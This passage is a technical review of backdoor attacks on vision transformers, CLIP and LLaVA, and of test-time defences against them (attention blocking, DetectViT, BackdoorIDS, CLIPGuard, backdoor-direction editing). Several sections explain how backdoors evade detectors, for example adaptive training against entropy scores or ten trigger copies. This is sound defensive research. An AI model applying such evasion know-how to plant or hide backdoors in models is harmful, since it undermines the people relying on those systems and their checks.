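A random window would overlap a trigger away from the image's edges by 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so on ResNet50 the map was only slightly better than chance. PatchConv's overlap of 0.27 looks low for a defence that removed most of the successful attacks. This may be because the average includes images on which the attack failed. The map is always for the predicted class, so there is no particular reason for it to highlight a trigger that didn't affect the prediction. If the overlap was close to zero on images where the attack failed, the overlap on successful attacks would be about 0.70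 for PatchConv, 0.77 for ViT-Base and 0.79 for CaiT.

Covering the trigger usually restored the correct class as well. ViT-Base classified 21.4% of the triggered images correctly without the defence and 66% with it, not far below its 73.2% accuracy on clean images of the same classes after blocking. On CaiT, correct predictions rose from 5.8% to 56.8%.

The effect of blocking varied widely between pairs of classes. On ViT-Base, it cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 6% when the attacker wanted locomotives classified as tiger beetles, but only from 68% to 30% when the attacker wanted mountain bikes classified as iPods. On ResNet50, blocking raised the success rate for mountain bikes and iPods from 42% to 62%, and the share of clean mountain bikes the model recognised fell from 74% to 38%. The square probably covered part of the bike instead of the trigger, and a black square may look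 a little like an iPod. Each pair has only 50 test images, so the figures for individual pairs are rough.

The failure on convolutional networks does not seem specific to Grad-CAM. On ResNet18, two other ways of making the map left the attack success rate at 42.2% and 43.2%, no lower than without a defence. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the architecture is responsible, but they also cite earlier defences that located triggers in convolutional networks when the trigger was visible in the training data. The difference they found may therefore apply mainly to hidden triggers.

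### Window size and training with missing tokens

A defender usually does not know the trigger's size. Subramanya and colleagues varied the window's width from 10 to 70 pixels and found the lowest attack success rate at 30 pixels, the trigger's width. Every size they tested was better than no defence, and accuracy on clean images of the source class changed little. A 10-pixel window can cover at most a ninth of the trigger, so even partial covering helped.

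A 70-pixel window did worse than a 30-pixel one, even though it could cover the whole trigger when slightly misplaced. The reason is less obvious, but the larger square hides nearly a tenth of the image, which may leave too little of the real object for the model to recover the correct class.

To reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images, Subramanya and colleagues also blocked regions during training. In one version, they put a black square over the region that most influenced the score for the labelled class, and in another they left out that region's tokens. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so leaving some out saves computation and avoids showing the model unnatural black squares. Both versions force the model to use more of the image instead of one small area.

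| Training of ViT-Base | Source-class accuracy, no blocking at test time | Attack success, no blocking at test time | Source-class accuracy with blocking | Attack success with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% | 16.4% |
| With black squares | 79.8% | 59.0% | 76.4% | 12.6% |
| With dropped tokens | 88.3% | 42.0% | 82.7% | 8.0% |

Training with dropped tokens lowered the attack success rate by 19 points before any blocking. Blocking at test time then reduced it from 42.0% to 8.0%.

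The comparison may not be entirely fair. Averages over ten pairs with 50 images each must be multiples of 0.2 points, so the exact source-class accuracies for dropped tokens, 88.33% and 82.67%, cannot come from ten pairs, but they could come from six. Accuracy on individual source classes ranged from 42% to 92% in the ordinary model, so a different selection of classes could account for part of the improvement.

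### Triggers without a single location

A warp bends the whole image, so there is no one place to cover. Subramanya and colleagues tried the defence on ViT-Base with WaNet's warp and, as a control, placed a black square in a random position.

| Defence | Attack success on warped images |
|---|---|
| None | 41.8% |
| Black square in a random position | 39.6% |
| Black square chosen by the attention map | 36.0% |

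Covering the position chosen by the map worked better than covering a random one by 3.6 points, or 18 images if the test used 500 as before. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the map still finds the region that contributes most to the target class, so covering it weakens the attack somewhat. But most of the warp remains visible, and more than a third of the images still activated the backdoor.

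*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) tested attention blocking against eleven attacks on a small ViT. Li centred a 30-pixel black square on the attention map's highest point, without first summing the values in a window. The table gives the attack success rate with the defence for six of these attacks.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
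| Patterned square | 12.6% | 22.0% | 7.6% |
| White square | 34.7% | 29.1% | 54.4% |
| Optimised square (Trojan-SQ) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Blended image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint trigger specific to each image | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 98.4% | 99.4% | 68.4% |

The other five attacks still worked on more than 99% of the images. Li concludes that the defence generally fails against triggers that are not small pasted squares. The one lower figure for the wave pattern may mean only that the attack was weak on that dataset, where Li's table has no random square for comparison.

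The results for squares also vary widely. A white square may survive partial covering better than a patterned one, because what remains is still white, whereas a broken pattern may no longer match what the model learned. The result for the optimised square is harder to explain, because the square is local and the defence should work on it unless it is too large for the window or the map's highest point lies outside it.

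### Optimised and repeated triggers

*PASTA* tested attention blocking on four datasets. Its table calls the defence BAVT and uses the same name for an attack from Subramanya and colleagues' paper, apparently the hidden trigger. These are the attack success rates with the defence:

| Trigger | ImageNet subset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 11.8% | 3.0% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
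| Hidden trigger | 50.0% | 72.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% |
| BadViT | 52.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| TrojViT | 94.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DBIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warp | 78.4% | 88.8% | 14.5% | 1.6% |
| *PASTA*, one fixed copy | 57.4% | 96.5% | 61.5% | 55.6% |
| *PASTA*, ten fixed copies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The defence stopped most pasted squares, which had worked on at least 97.8% of images without it. The figures for the hidden trigger are far above the 16.4% that Subramanya and colleagues reported for ViT-Base, so their main result may depend on the model, the training or details of the defence.

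TrojViT and DBIA may have survived because their triggers are too large for a small window to cover completely. Size cannot explain why BadViT survived, since its trigger fills a single patch and is designed to attract attention. Covering that patch with a black square would remove the whole trigger, so a success rate above 98% on three datasets means that the square left at least part of the trigger visible on nearly every image. This is surprising, because *PASTA*'s own attention maps show a clear shift towards the trigger for the earlier attacks on vision transformers. Those maps use plain rollout, while Subramanya and colleagues' original defence uses the gradient version, and the two may highlight different places.

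Blocking worked better than expected against the warp on CIFAR-100, where it nearly eliminated the backdoor even though the warp has no single location. The warp was much fainter on the CIFAR datasets, with an average norm of 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, compared with 39.2 on the ImageNet subset, so a black square anywhere in the image might have been enough to disturb it. *PASTA* did not test randomly placed squares, so its results cannot separate the effect of the map from the effect of covering part of the image.

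Ten copies of a patch-sized trigger defeat a defence that covers a single 30-pixel window. The window touches at most nine patches, so at least one copy remains intact even if all ten are next to each other, and usually more do if they are spread out. Better attention maps would not solve this problem, because the defence covers only one place.

The loss of clean accuracy was also less predictable than the two-point drop for ViT-Base suggests, because the defence barely lowered accuracy on one backdoored model but lowered it greatly on another trained for the same task. With the defence, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 61.3% for the model with the hidden trigger to 96.9% for the one with TrojViT, and was 73.9% for *PASTA*'s own backdoored model.

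### Attention as evidence

Attackers can also train backdoors whose triggers cause no obvious anomaly in the model's attention, as Wang, Wang and Jing (2025) did in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. *PASTA* likewise produced triggered images whose attention maps closely resemble those of clean images.

A trigger can change the predicted class without changing the attention map. Information travels from a patch to the [CLS] token only through attention, but the content that a token passes on can change while its attention weight stays the same. If a patch has a weight of 0.02 and one entry of its value vector changes by 50, the [CLS] token receives a change of 1. A patch with a weight of 0.5 would need a change of only 2 to have the same effect, yet plain rollout would show it as 25 times more influential. *PASTA* does not determine how the network picks up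 its trigger, so this arithmetic shows only that a trigger could work this way.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) draws a similar distinction, using "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes along, not for the exact changes in a transformer's internal vectors. Rollout leaves out both the perceptrons and the value vectors, so even a faithful rollout map would be incomplete evidence about why the model chose a class.

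Gradient rollout is somewhat better suited to finding triggers, because the gradients depend on the content of the tokens and on the class. If a trigger changes the predicted class, the defender computes the map for a different class, and this map can change even when the attention weights do not. That may be why attention blocking reduced the success rate of *PASTA*'s single trigger to 56–61% on three datasets, even though the plain maps barely changed. But clean accuracy also fell, which suggests that the black squares may instead have disturbed the model more generally.

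An attention map is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for showing that an image is safe. If a small square of background dominates the map for the predicted class, a defender has good reason to investigate, although an unusual but harmless object could produce the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found that a blended trigger did not pull all the attention heads to one region, so an ordinary-looking map is weak evidence of safety even when the attacker has not tried to hide the trigger from it. Covering a suspicious region tests its influence more directly than the map, especially if the defender also covers random regions of the same size and compares the changes in the prediction.

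## Detectors that compare attention heads or mask the image step by step

Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, so its map doesn't show whether they differ. DetectViT, a test-time detector from Huang and colleagues, compares the heads with one another. An earlier detector from largely the same group, BackdoorIDS, masks more and more of the image and checks for a sudden change in the encoder's output. Neither needs information about the trigger or the task's classes, so both can work with image-captioning models.

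### Agreement between heads

On a clean image, the heads in a layer usually attend to different places but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all the heads attend to a conspicuous local trigger, which they call complete hijacking. With a faint trigger spread across the image, some heads attend to almost every patch and others to only a few, which they call partial hijacking.

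To measure both, DetectViT takes the [CLS] token's attention weights for the image patches, separately for each head, and rescales them to add up to one. If aₕ is the list of weights for head h, and the layer has H heads, its two scores are

c = average of (aₕ · aₖ) / (‖aₕ‖ ‖aₖ‖) over all pairs of heads h and k

v = (1/H) Σₕ (Eₕ − Ē)², where Eₕ = −Σᵢ aₕᵢ ln aₕᵢ

The overlap score c is 1 if all heads distribute their attention identically and close to 0 if they attend to almost no patches in common. Eₕ is the entropy of a head's attention, and Ē is its average over the heads. e raised to the power Eₕ is roughly the number of patches the head spreads its attention over, so v is large when some heads are much more concentrated than others. DetectViT uses the highest c and the highest v from any layer.

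An invented example with two heads and four patches shows how the scores behave:

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Overlap c | Entropy variance v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Local trigger in patch 3 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.996 | 0 |
| Spread trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

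The local trigger makes the two heads almost identical. With the spread trigger, head 1 uses all four patches and head 2 effectively uses 1.2, so the variance in entropy between the heads rises.

Attention heads in real models overlap more than these, even on clean images. In the layer with the most overlap, the average overlap on DeiT-tiny was 0.840 for clean images and 1.000 for images with BadViT's trigger. The gap was narrower for TrojViT on DeiT-small, with 0.932 for clean images and 0.982 for images with the trigger. TrojViT puts several optimised squares in different patches, so different heads may attend to different squares.

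### Thresholds and results

The defender computes both scores for 128 images presumed to be clean, which can come from any source, and sets each score's threshold at its mean plus three standard deviations. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. If the scores were normally distributed, each threshold would flag about 0.13% of similar clean images.

Huang and colleagues calibrated the detector on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and tested it on nine attacks, four in the main experiments and five in an appendix.

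| Attack | Model and test images | Trigger | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-tiny, Caltech-101 | Patch-sized | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-small, TinyImageNet | Several squares | 90.8% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ImageNet | Patch-sized | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | Spread (blended) | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| BadEncoder | ViT-tiny, GTSRB | Local | 99.4% | 5.3% |
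| DRUPE | ViT-tiny, GTSRB | Local | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| Optimised blend | CLIP, ImageNet | Spread | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Low-frequency | ViT-small, TinyImageNet | Spread (smooth) | 93.4% | 7.1% |
| Label-Consistent | ViT-small, TinyImageNet | Clean-label attack | 94.0% | 6.5% |

The two perfect detection rates are for triggers that fill exactly one image patch. BadCLIP's trigger is a 32-pixel square in the centre of a 224-pixel image. This version of CLIP cuts the image into seven rows of seven 32-pixel patches, so the square exactly covers the middle one. That is probably the easiest case for the overlap score, and the paper reports no test with either trigger shifted out of line with the patches.

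The overlap score alone found all or most of the BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP images but none of the BadVision images. Every BadVision detection came from the entropy variance. A trigger's appearance does not always predict which score will detect it. DRUPE, for example, uses a local trigger, and its training keeps triggered images statistically close to clean ones. DetectViT found it almost entirely through the entropy variance.

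TrojViT's backdoor is in the classification layer, so the encoder is clean. The trigger still attracts attention in the encoder, much as an adversarial example might, so an alarm from DetectViT does not prove that the encoder contains a backdoor.

Most of the false alarm rates are far above the rate expected under the three-sigma rule, and the shape of the score distribution explains little of the excess. In the TrojViT experiment, 99.1% of the clean test images had overlap scores within three standard deviations of their own mean, so thresholds based on those images would have flagged at most 0.9%. The false alarm rate was 4.2%, which suggests that the main problem was calibrating on a different kind of image. Across seven calibration sources, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.2% to 13.7% with 128 images, and reached 20.3% with 64 photographs of food. The detection rate barely depended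 on the source. A defender who has even a hundred typical images from the system's own traffic should probably calibrate on those.

DetectViT takes 0.012 to 0.023 seconds per image on one graphics card, including the time to run the model normally, which accounts for most of it. It needs access to the attention weights, so it can't be used on models available only through a commercial interface. Some fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, so systems using that software would have to compute them separately. The method also needs a [CLS] token, which some encoders lack.

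### Training against the scores

Huang and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who penalises one or both scores while training the backdoor. Their results don't quite support their conclusion that the two signals are "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors" and that an attacker cannot suppress them without destroying the attack.

| Attack | Scores penalised | Attack success rate | Detection rate | Performance on clean images |
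|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.0% |
| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.7% |
| BadCLIP | None | 99.99% | 100% | 61.4% |
| BadCLIP | Both | 14.9% | 0.3% | 61.4% |
| BadVision | None | 99% | 96% | 85.4 |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 35% | 0% | 85.2 |

(For BadVision, the last column is a caption quality score.)

The adaptive version of BadViT ruined the model's accuracy, and DetectViT still flagged every triggered image. BadVision did much better. DetectViT flagged 96 of the original attack's 100 triggered images, so at most four could have succeeded undetected. The adaptive version succeeded on 35 and raised no alarms, and the captions for clean images were nearly as good as before. An attacker who can try again with another image may well accept a 35% success rate.

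The adaptive test on TrojViT changed nothing, because that attack does not retrain the encoder. A harder test would let the attacker redesign the trigger.

Huang and colleagues also did not test triggers designed to leave attention undisturbed, though they cite the attention-imperceptible attack of Wang, Wang and Jing. It is hard to guess how DetectViT would do against such triggers. *PASTA* evaluated its own trigger on attention maps averaged over the heads, and an average can hide a change in overlap. In the invented example, the two clean heads average to 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40. If a trigger made both heads match that average, the averaged map would stay the same while the overlap rose from 0.31 to 1. But a trigger that changed only the content of the tokens, and not the attention weights, would leave both scores unchanged.

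### Covering the image in growing steps

BackdoorIDS uses only the embedding, the vector that an encoder produces for the whole image. Huang and colleagues observed that an active trigger dominates the embedding, so covering other parts of the image hardly changes it. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor switches off and the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the image's actual content. The embedding of a clean image changes more evenly as the mask grows.

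The method has four steps:

1. The defender divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of cells, which need not match the transformer's patches.
2. The defender covers the cells one by one in random order, without uncovering any, and computes the embedding at each step. The sequence stops when three quarters of the cells are covered, because beyond that point clean embeddings jump too.
3. The defender measures the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a factor s. The result is a radius.
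4. A clustering method called DBSCAN links embeddings that lie within this radius of one another, provided that enough of them are close together. If the sequence forms more than one cluster, the defender flags the image.

If s is 50 and the first five embeddings of a triggered image differ by 0.0004 on average, the radius is 0.02, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two clusters. If the first five embeddings of a clean image differ by 0.004 on average, the same s gives a radius of 0.2, and embeddings that drift gradually stay in one cluster.

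The radius is calculated from each image, and the defender needs no clean images for calibration. The defender still has to choose a factor s that suits the encoder. Huang and colleagues chose 50 for CLIP and LLaVA and 5 for ResNets after seeing how these encoders' embeddings behaved.

The growing mask eventually covers far more of the image than random patch dropping does, but a trigger inside a single cell still has a 25% chance of never being covered. BadViT's trigger, a 16-pixel square, is only slightly wider than a 14-pixel cell, and about 77% of its area lies in the corner cell. If the trigger fails only when that cell is covered, BackdoorIDS should detect about three quarters of the triggered images, plus a few by false alarm. The measured rate was 80.8%.

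The BackdoorIDS paper tested two attacks on transformers, one with a local trigger and one with a trigger spread across the image. The DetectViT paper later tested BackdoorIDS as a baseline against more attacks. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Attack | Trigger | BackdoorIDS paper | DetectViT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Patch-sized | 95.8%, 25.8% | 93.2%, 16.9% |
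| BadVision | Spread (blended) | 97.0%, 23.8% | 96.0%, 16.0% |
| BadViT | Patch-sized | – | 80.8%, 9.7% |
| Optimised blend | Spread | – | 45.0%, 12.8% |
| Label-Consistent | Clean-label attack | – | 14.6%, 25.5% |
| TrojViT | Several squares | – | 5.0%, 10.8% |
| Low-frequency | Spread (smooth) | – | 0%, 26.0% |

The first paper's results suggest that BackdoorIDS handles spread triggers as well as local ones. Later results are much worse, with detection rates of 96%, 45% and 0% for three spread triggers. The failure on TrojViT is expected because that backdoor is not in the encoder. Huang and colleagues suggest that an image with the low-frequency trigger has an embedding much like that of a clean image.

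The false alarm rates for BadCLIP and BadVision fell by eight or nine points between the two papers, and the detection rates fell slightly. A larger s would have this effect, so the settings may have changed.

False alarms are the main drawback. When Huang and colleagues counted every flagged clean image as an error, CLIP's accuracy on clean images fell from 61.4% to 46.9%, while BadCLIP's success rate fell from almost 100% to 4.1%. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 cells cut false alarms from 25.8% to 6.7%, with a detection rate of 86.4%. This grid looks like a better compromise for most uses, although they did not report results with it for BadVision. The random order of the cells had little effect, with detection rates between 95.0% and 96.5% over ten different orders. JPEG compression had a larger effect, and detection of BadCLIP failed once image quality dropped below 40 out of 100.

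Huang and colleagues did not test BackdoorIDS against an adaptive attacker. The method depends on an abrupt change, so a backdoor that weakened gradually as the mask grew might go undetected.

### Testing and repairing regions in CLIP

A defender can also mask part of an image to find what to repair. CLIP compares an image's embedding with those of short texts and picks the best match. In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) use masking in a defence called CLIPGuard, which tries to remove the trigger and keep the rest of the image.

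CLIPGuard first covers one grid cell at a time, uncovering it again before the next, and records how far the embedding moves. In the most sensitive areas, a separate segmentation model, SAM, outlines distinct regions. The defence then fills in each region with plausible background and scores it:

score = α × (change in the embedding) + β × (fall in similarity to the best-matching texts)

Here α and β are weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard keeps the filled-in version. It fills in high-resolution images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and smaller images with a simpler method that extends the surrounding pixels.

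The defender needs only embeddings and text similarities, not CLIP's weights or attention. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also say the defender needs no clean validation data, but they say the threshold for sensitive areas depends on the dataset, and it isn't clear how a defender would set it without examples.

They tested the defence on a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches. These are the results for three triggers on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Imagenette, ten easy classes from ImageNet:

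| Trigger | Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | STL-10 | 98.2% | 2.9% | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| Blended | STL-10 | 97.3% | 6.2% | 90.6% | 84.3% |
| BadCLIP | STL-10 | 98.2% | 3.3% | 88.6% | 81.7% |
| Pasted square | Imagenette | 93.2% | 4.1% | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| Blended | Imagenette | 99.4% | 5.9% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
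| BadCLIP | Imagenette | 98.8% | 2.1% | 58.6% | 55.3% |

Clean accuracy falls on STL-10 because the score can flag the main object as a trigger. Covering a dog's head also moves the embedding and makes "a photo of a dog" match less well. The accuracy on Imagenette is harder to explain, because it is only 58–62% before any defence, even though the ten classes were chosen to be easy.

CLIPGuard's success against blended triggers is also surprising, since these triggers have no single region to remove. CLIPGuard may fill in so much of the image that too little of the blend remains to activate the backdoor, but the paper doesn't report how much it replaces. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested BDMAE, which also masks and restores parts of the image, on four versions of LLaVA with a blended trigger. The backdoor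 still worked on 96–100% of the images. Both results can be right because LLaVA is a different kind of model, but CLIPGuard's results on triggers spread across the image need to be replicated.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report neither detection rates nor false alarm rates, and they tested no adaptive attacker or attention-preserving trigger.

### What each detector costs a defender

The table compares the three defences on transformers. The times come from the same model of graphics card, though the tasks differ.

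| | DetectViT | BackdoorIDS | CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Attention weights, about 100 clean images | Embeddings | Embeddings, text similarities, two extra models |
| Spread triggers | 93–99% detected | 0–97% detected | Attack success cut to about 6% |
| False alarm rate | 0.2–7% with wildlife calibration | 10–26% | Not reported |
| Time per image | 0.01–0.02 s | About 0.2 s, or 3.3 s for LLaVA | 0.16–0.95 s with an 8 by 8 grid |
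| Adaptive attacker | Tested, partly evaded | Not tested | Not tested |

If one in 1,000 incoming images carried BadVision's trigger, about one in 32 DetectViT alarms and one in 167 BackdoorIDS alarms would be genuine, based on the detection and false-alarm rates in the DetectViT paper. Using either detector to reject images automatically would annoy many users, because nearly all the rejected images would be clean. DetectViT needs little enough computation to run on every image and pass suspicious ones to a slower check.

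The slower method's extra time matters less for LLaVA, which took 9.9 seconds to write a caption in the original BackdoorIDS experiment, compared with 3.2 seconds for masking.

### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a test of DetectViT or BackdoorIDS. The closest outside support for comparing heads comes from Zhang and colleagues, who planted backdoors in the small module that connects LLaVA's image encoder to its language model and left the encoder itself clean. Their detector, CleanSight, measures how much each head in the language model's middle layers attends to the image compared with the user's text.

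Triggers raised this ratio sharply. CleanSight compares the ratios with those from 200 clean examples and, if they are abnormal, suppresses the image tokens that receive the most attention. Across six attacks and four datasets, it reduced attack success rates from 92–100% to less than 5%. The attacks included a blended trigger and WaNet's warp, which neither paper by Huang and colleagues tested. Keeping the heads separate also worked better than averaging them, consistent with the assumption behind DetectViT's design.

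Two further experiments suggest that these backdoors depend partly on attention. When Zhang and colleagues forced the language model to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the image. When they removed 90% of the image tokens at random, the backdoor still worked almost every time. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that triggers make attention heads unusually similar in text-only models. These results don't test DetectViT's scores or thresholds on a vision encoder, but they make the underlying signal more believable.

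Independent evidence on embedding-based detectors mostly concerns DeDe, which tries to reconstruct an image from its embedding and flags large errors. Huang and colleagues compared both their methods with it. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, found that DeDe performed close to chance on several attacks, including BadCLIP. They attribute this to image size, since DeDe was designed for 64-pixel images and their tests used 224-pixel ones. The BackdoorIDS results fit that explanation. DeDe detected 89% of triggered images when they were 32 pixels wide and 7% when they were 336 pixels wide, so outperforming it on large images is weak evidence that a detector works well.

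Chen and colleagues propose a detector that uses a diffusion model to generate a new image from the original's embedding, then checks whether the two images show the same thing. It found 92.2% of BadCLIP's triggered images, and 83.2% of the images it flagged had a trigger. If half the test images carried a trigger, as the results of the weakest detectors suggest, its false alarm rate was about 19%, similar to that of BackdoorIDS. The embedding may not separate clean and triggered images as well as the attention heads do.

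Song et al. (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, flag images whose embeddings lie far from a region where clean images cluster. They report better detection than existing methods on several datasets. Huang and colleagues cite this detector but do not compare DetectViT with it, so it is unclear which would do better on the same CLIP model.

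## Triggers spread over the whole image, traced inside the network

BackdoorIDS had very uneven results on triggers that cover the whole image, which otherwise have little in common. Some add the same faint picture to every image, while others warp or recolour the existing image, so the change varies from one image to the next. Karayalçin and colleagues traced several spread and local triggers through the layers of vision transformers to see where the network picks them up. They also used their findings to remove backdoors and to look for them in a model's weights.

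### How spread triggers use the image

Among triggers spread over the whole image, a fixed blended picture depends least on the image's content. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used fixed patterns to plant backdoors in face recognition systems. They achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000. In the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues examined, the blended picture is a Hello Kitty cartoon. Each patch position receives a different piece of the cartoon, which stays the same from image to image.

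A reflection also adds a second picture, but reflections occur naturally in photographs. Liu and colleagues modelled three kinds: a reflection as sharp as the main scene, an out-of-focus reflection, and a double image from thick glass. They used many different reflections so the network could not rely on one fixed pattern. With less than 3.3% of the training data poisoned and all labels correct, the attack still worked at least 75% of the time.

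A warp trigger adds no content to the image. Nguyen and Tran avoided simple rotations and changes of perspective because a photograph taken from another angle could contain the same change by accident. In ordinary training, their networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so the researchers had to change the training to prevent this. The attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the warped images were photographed from a screen.

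In *BppAttack* (BPP stands for "bits per pixel"), Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) reduced the number of colours in the image. Their usual setting of 5 bits per colour channel allows 32 values instead of 256, spaced about 8 brightness levels apart. A uniform area of brightness 100 falls between two permitted values, 98.7 and 106.9. Dithering gives about five pixels in six the lower value and the rest the higher one, so the area still averages about 100. People are poor at noticing such changes in colour depth, but a network can learn the fine speckle they leave.

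The fifth kind of trigger is a hidden message, used in the "sample-specific backdoor attack" (SSBA) that Li, Li and colleagues introduced in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020). A separate network encodes the same short string into each image as faint noise that covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next. Li and colleagues argue that most earlier defences worked only because all triggered images shared one pattern.

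| Trigger | What it does to the image | Are the pixel changes the same in every image? | What the attacker controlled in the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | Mixes in a fixed picture | Nearly | Training data |
| Reflection | Adds a second scene | No | Training data |
| Warp | Moves existing pixels | No, only the shifts are | The whole training process |
| BPP | Rounds the colours | No, only the rule is | The whole training process |
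| SSBA | Adds noise that encodes a string | No | Training data |

Wang and colleagues asked 40 people to tell triggered traffic signs from genuine ones. They were wrong 49.4% of the time for BPP (guessing would give 50%), 30.9% for the warp and 9.8% for reflections. In both this comparison and the earlier test of the warp, the researchers had invented the trigger that performed best.

Using attention to decide where to place a spread trigger seems to help an attacker only a little. Guo and colleagues designed a trigger that changes the image mainly where the gradients of a transformer's attention are largest. They compared this with changing randomly chosen pixels in three versions of the attack on a DeiT model. Random pixels gave a higher success rate in two versions, and attention gave a higher rate in the third (94.8% against 90.5%).

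### The backdoor direction

Karayalçin and colleagues started from pairs of images, each with a clean and a triggered version of the same scene. They ran both versions through the model and compared the activations, the numbers that represent an image at a given layer. If aᵢ is the activation for clean image i and aᵢ′ the activation for its triggered version, the backdoor direction at that layer is the average difference over n pairs:

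r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)

Most of the image content cancels because both versions show the same scene, leaving the trigger's average effect. One direction is calculated from the [CLS] token alone, which has 768 numbers in ViT-B/16, and another from all 197 tokens joined end to end, which have 151,296.

A difference between two sets of activations does not prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they used a method called steering. They added r to the activations of clean images and counted how many the model then assigned to the target class. They also subtracted r from the activations of triggered images and counted how many returned to their correct class.

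A second test changes the weights permanently. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which used it to stop language models refusing requests. It replaces each matrix W that writes to the tokens with

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

where r̂ is r divided by its own length, so that r̂ has length 1. In a vision transformer, the matrices in question are the one that turns patches into tokens and the output matrices of every attention step and perceptron. The edit has the same effect as deleting the part of each activation that points along r̂. Fixed terms such as the position codes can still contribute to that part, but they contribute equally to every image and so cannot signal a trigger.

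### An example with two numbers per token

Suppose a token has only two numbers, and two images give these activations:

| Image | Clean | Triggered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 7) | (2, 5) |
| B | (4, 0) | (8, 3) | (4, 3) |

The average difference is r = (3, 4). Adding it to the clean version of A gives (4, 6), close to the triggered version. Subtracting it from the triggered version of B gives (5, −1), close to the clean version. Neither match is exact because the trigger's effect varies between images.

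The length of r is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a matrix W with two columns, (2, 1) and (1, 3). Each column is what one input unit writes to the token. The product r̂ᵀW measures how much of each column points along r̂:

r̂ᵀW = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = (2, 3)

The formula subtracts 2r̂ from the first column and 3r̂ from the second:

(2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

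(1, 3) − (1.8, 2.4) = (−0.8, 0.6)

Both new columns are at right angles to r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along the backdoor direction, whatever the input. Without dividing r by its length to get r̂, the first column would become (2, 1) − 10 × (3, 4) = (−28, −39), which would wreck the model.

In this example, the edit removes half of what the token can represent. In ViT-B/16, it removes only one of 768 dimensions, so it should interfere much less with how the model processes ordinary images.

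### Results on 33 models

Karayalçin and colleagues used public ViT-B/16 models with backdoors and averaged the results over the 33 in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time. The table shows the effect of editing the weights.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images classified correctly after |
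|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

Steering had a weaker effect. Adding the direction for all tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, but subtracting it restored the correct class for only 53.8% of triggered images. With the [CLS] direction alone, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. Karayalçin and colleagues steered at a single layer and did not tune the strength, so better settings might exist. Some of the trigger's effect may also remain in the other tokens and reach the [CLS] token later.

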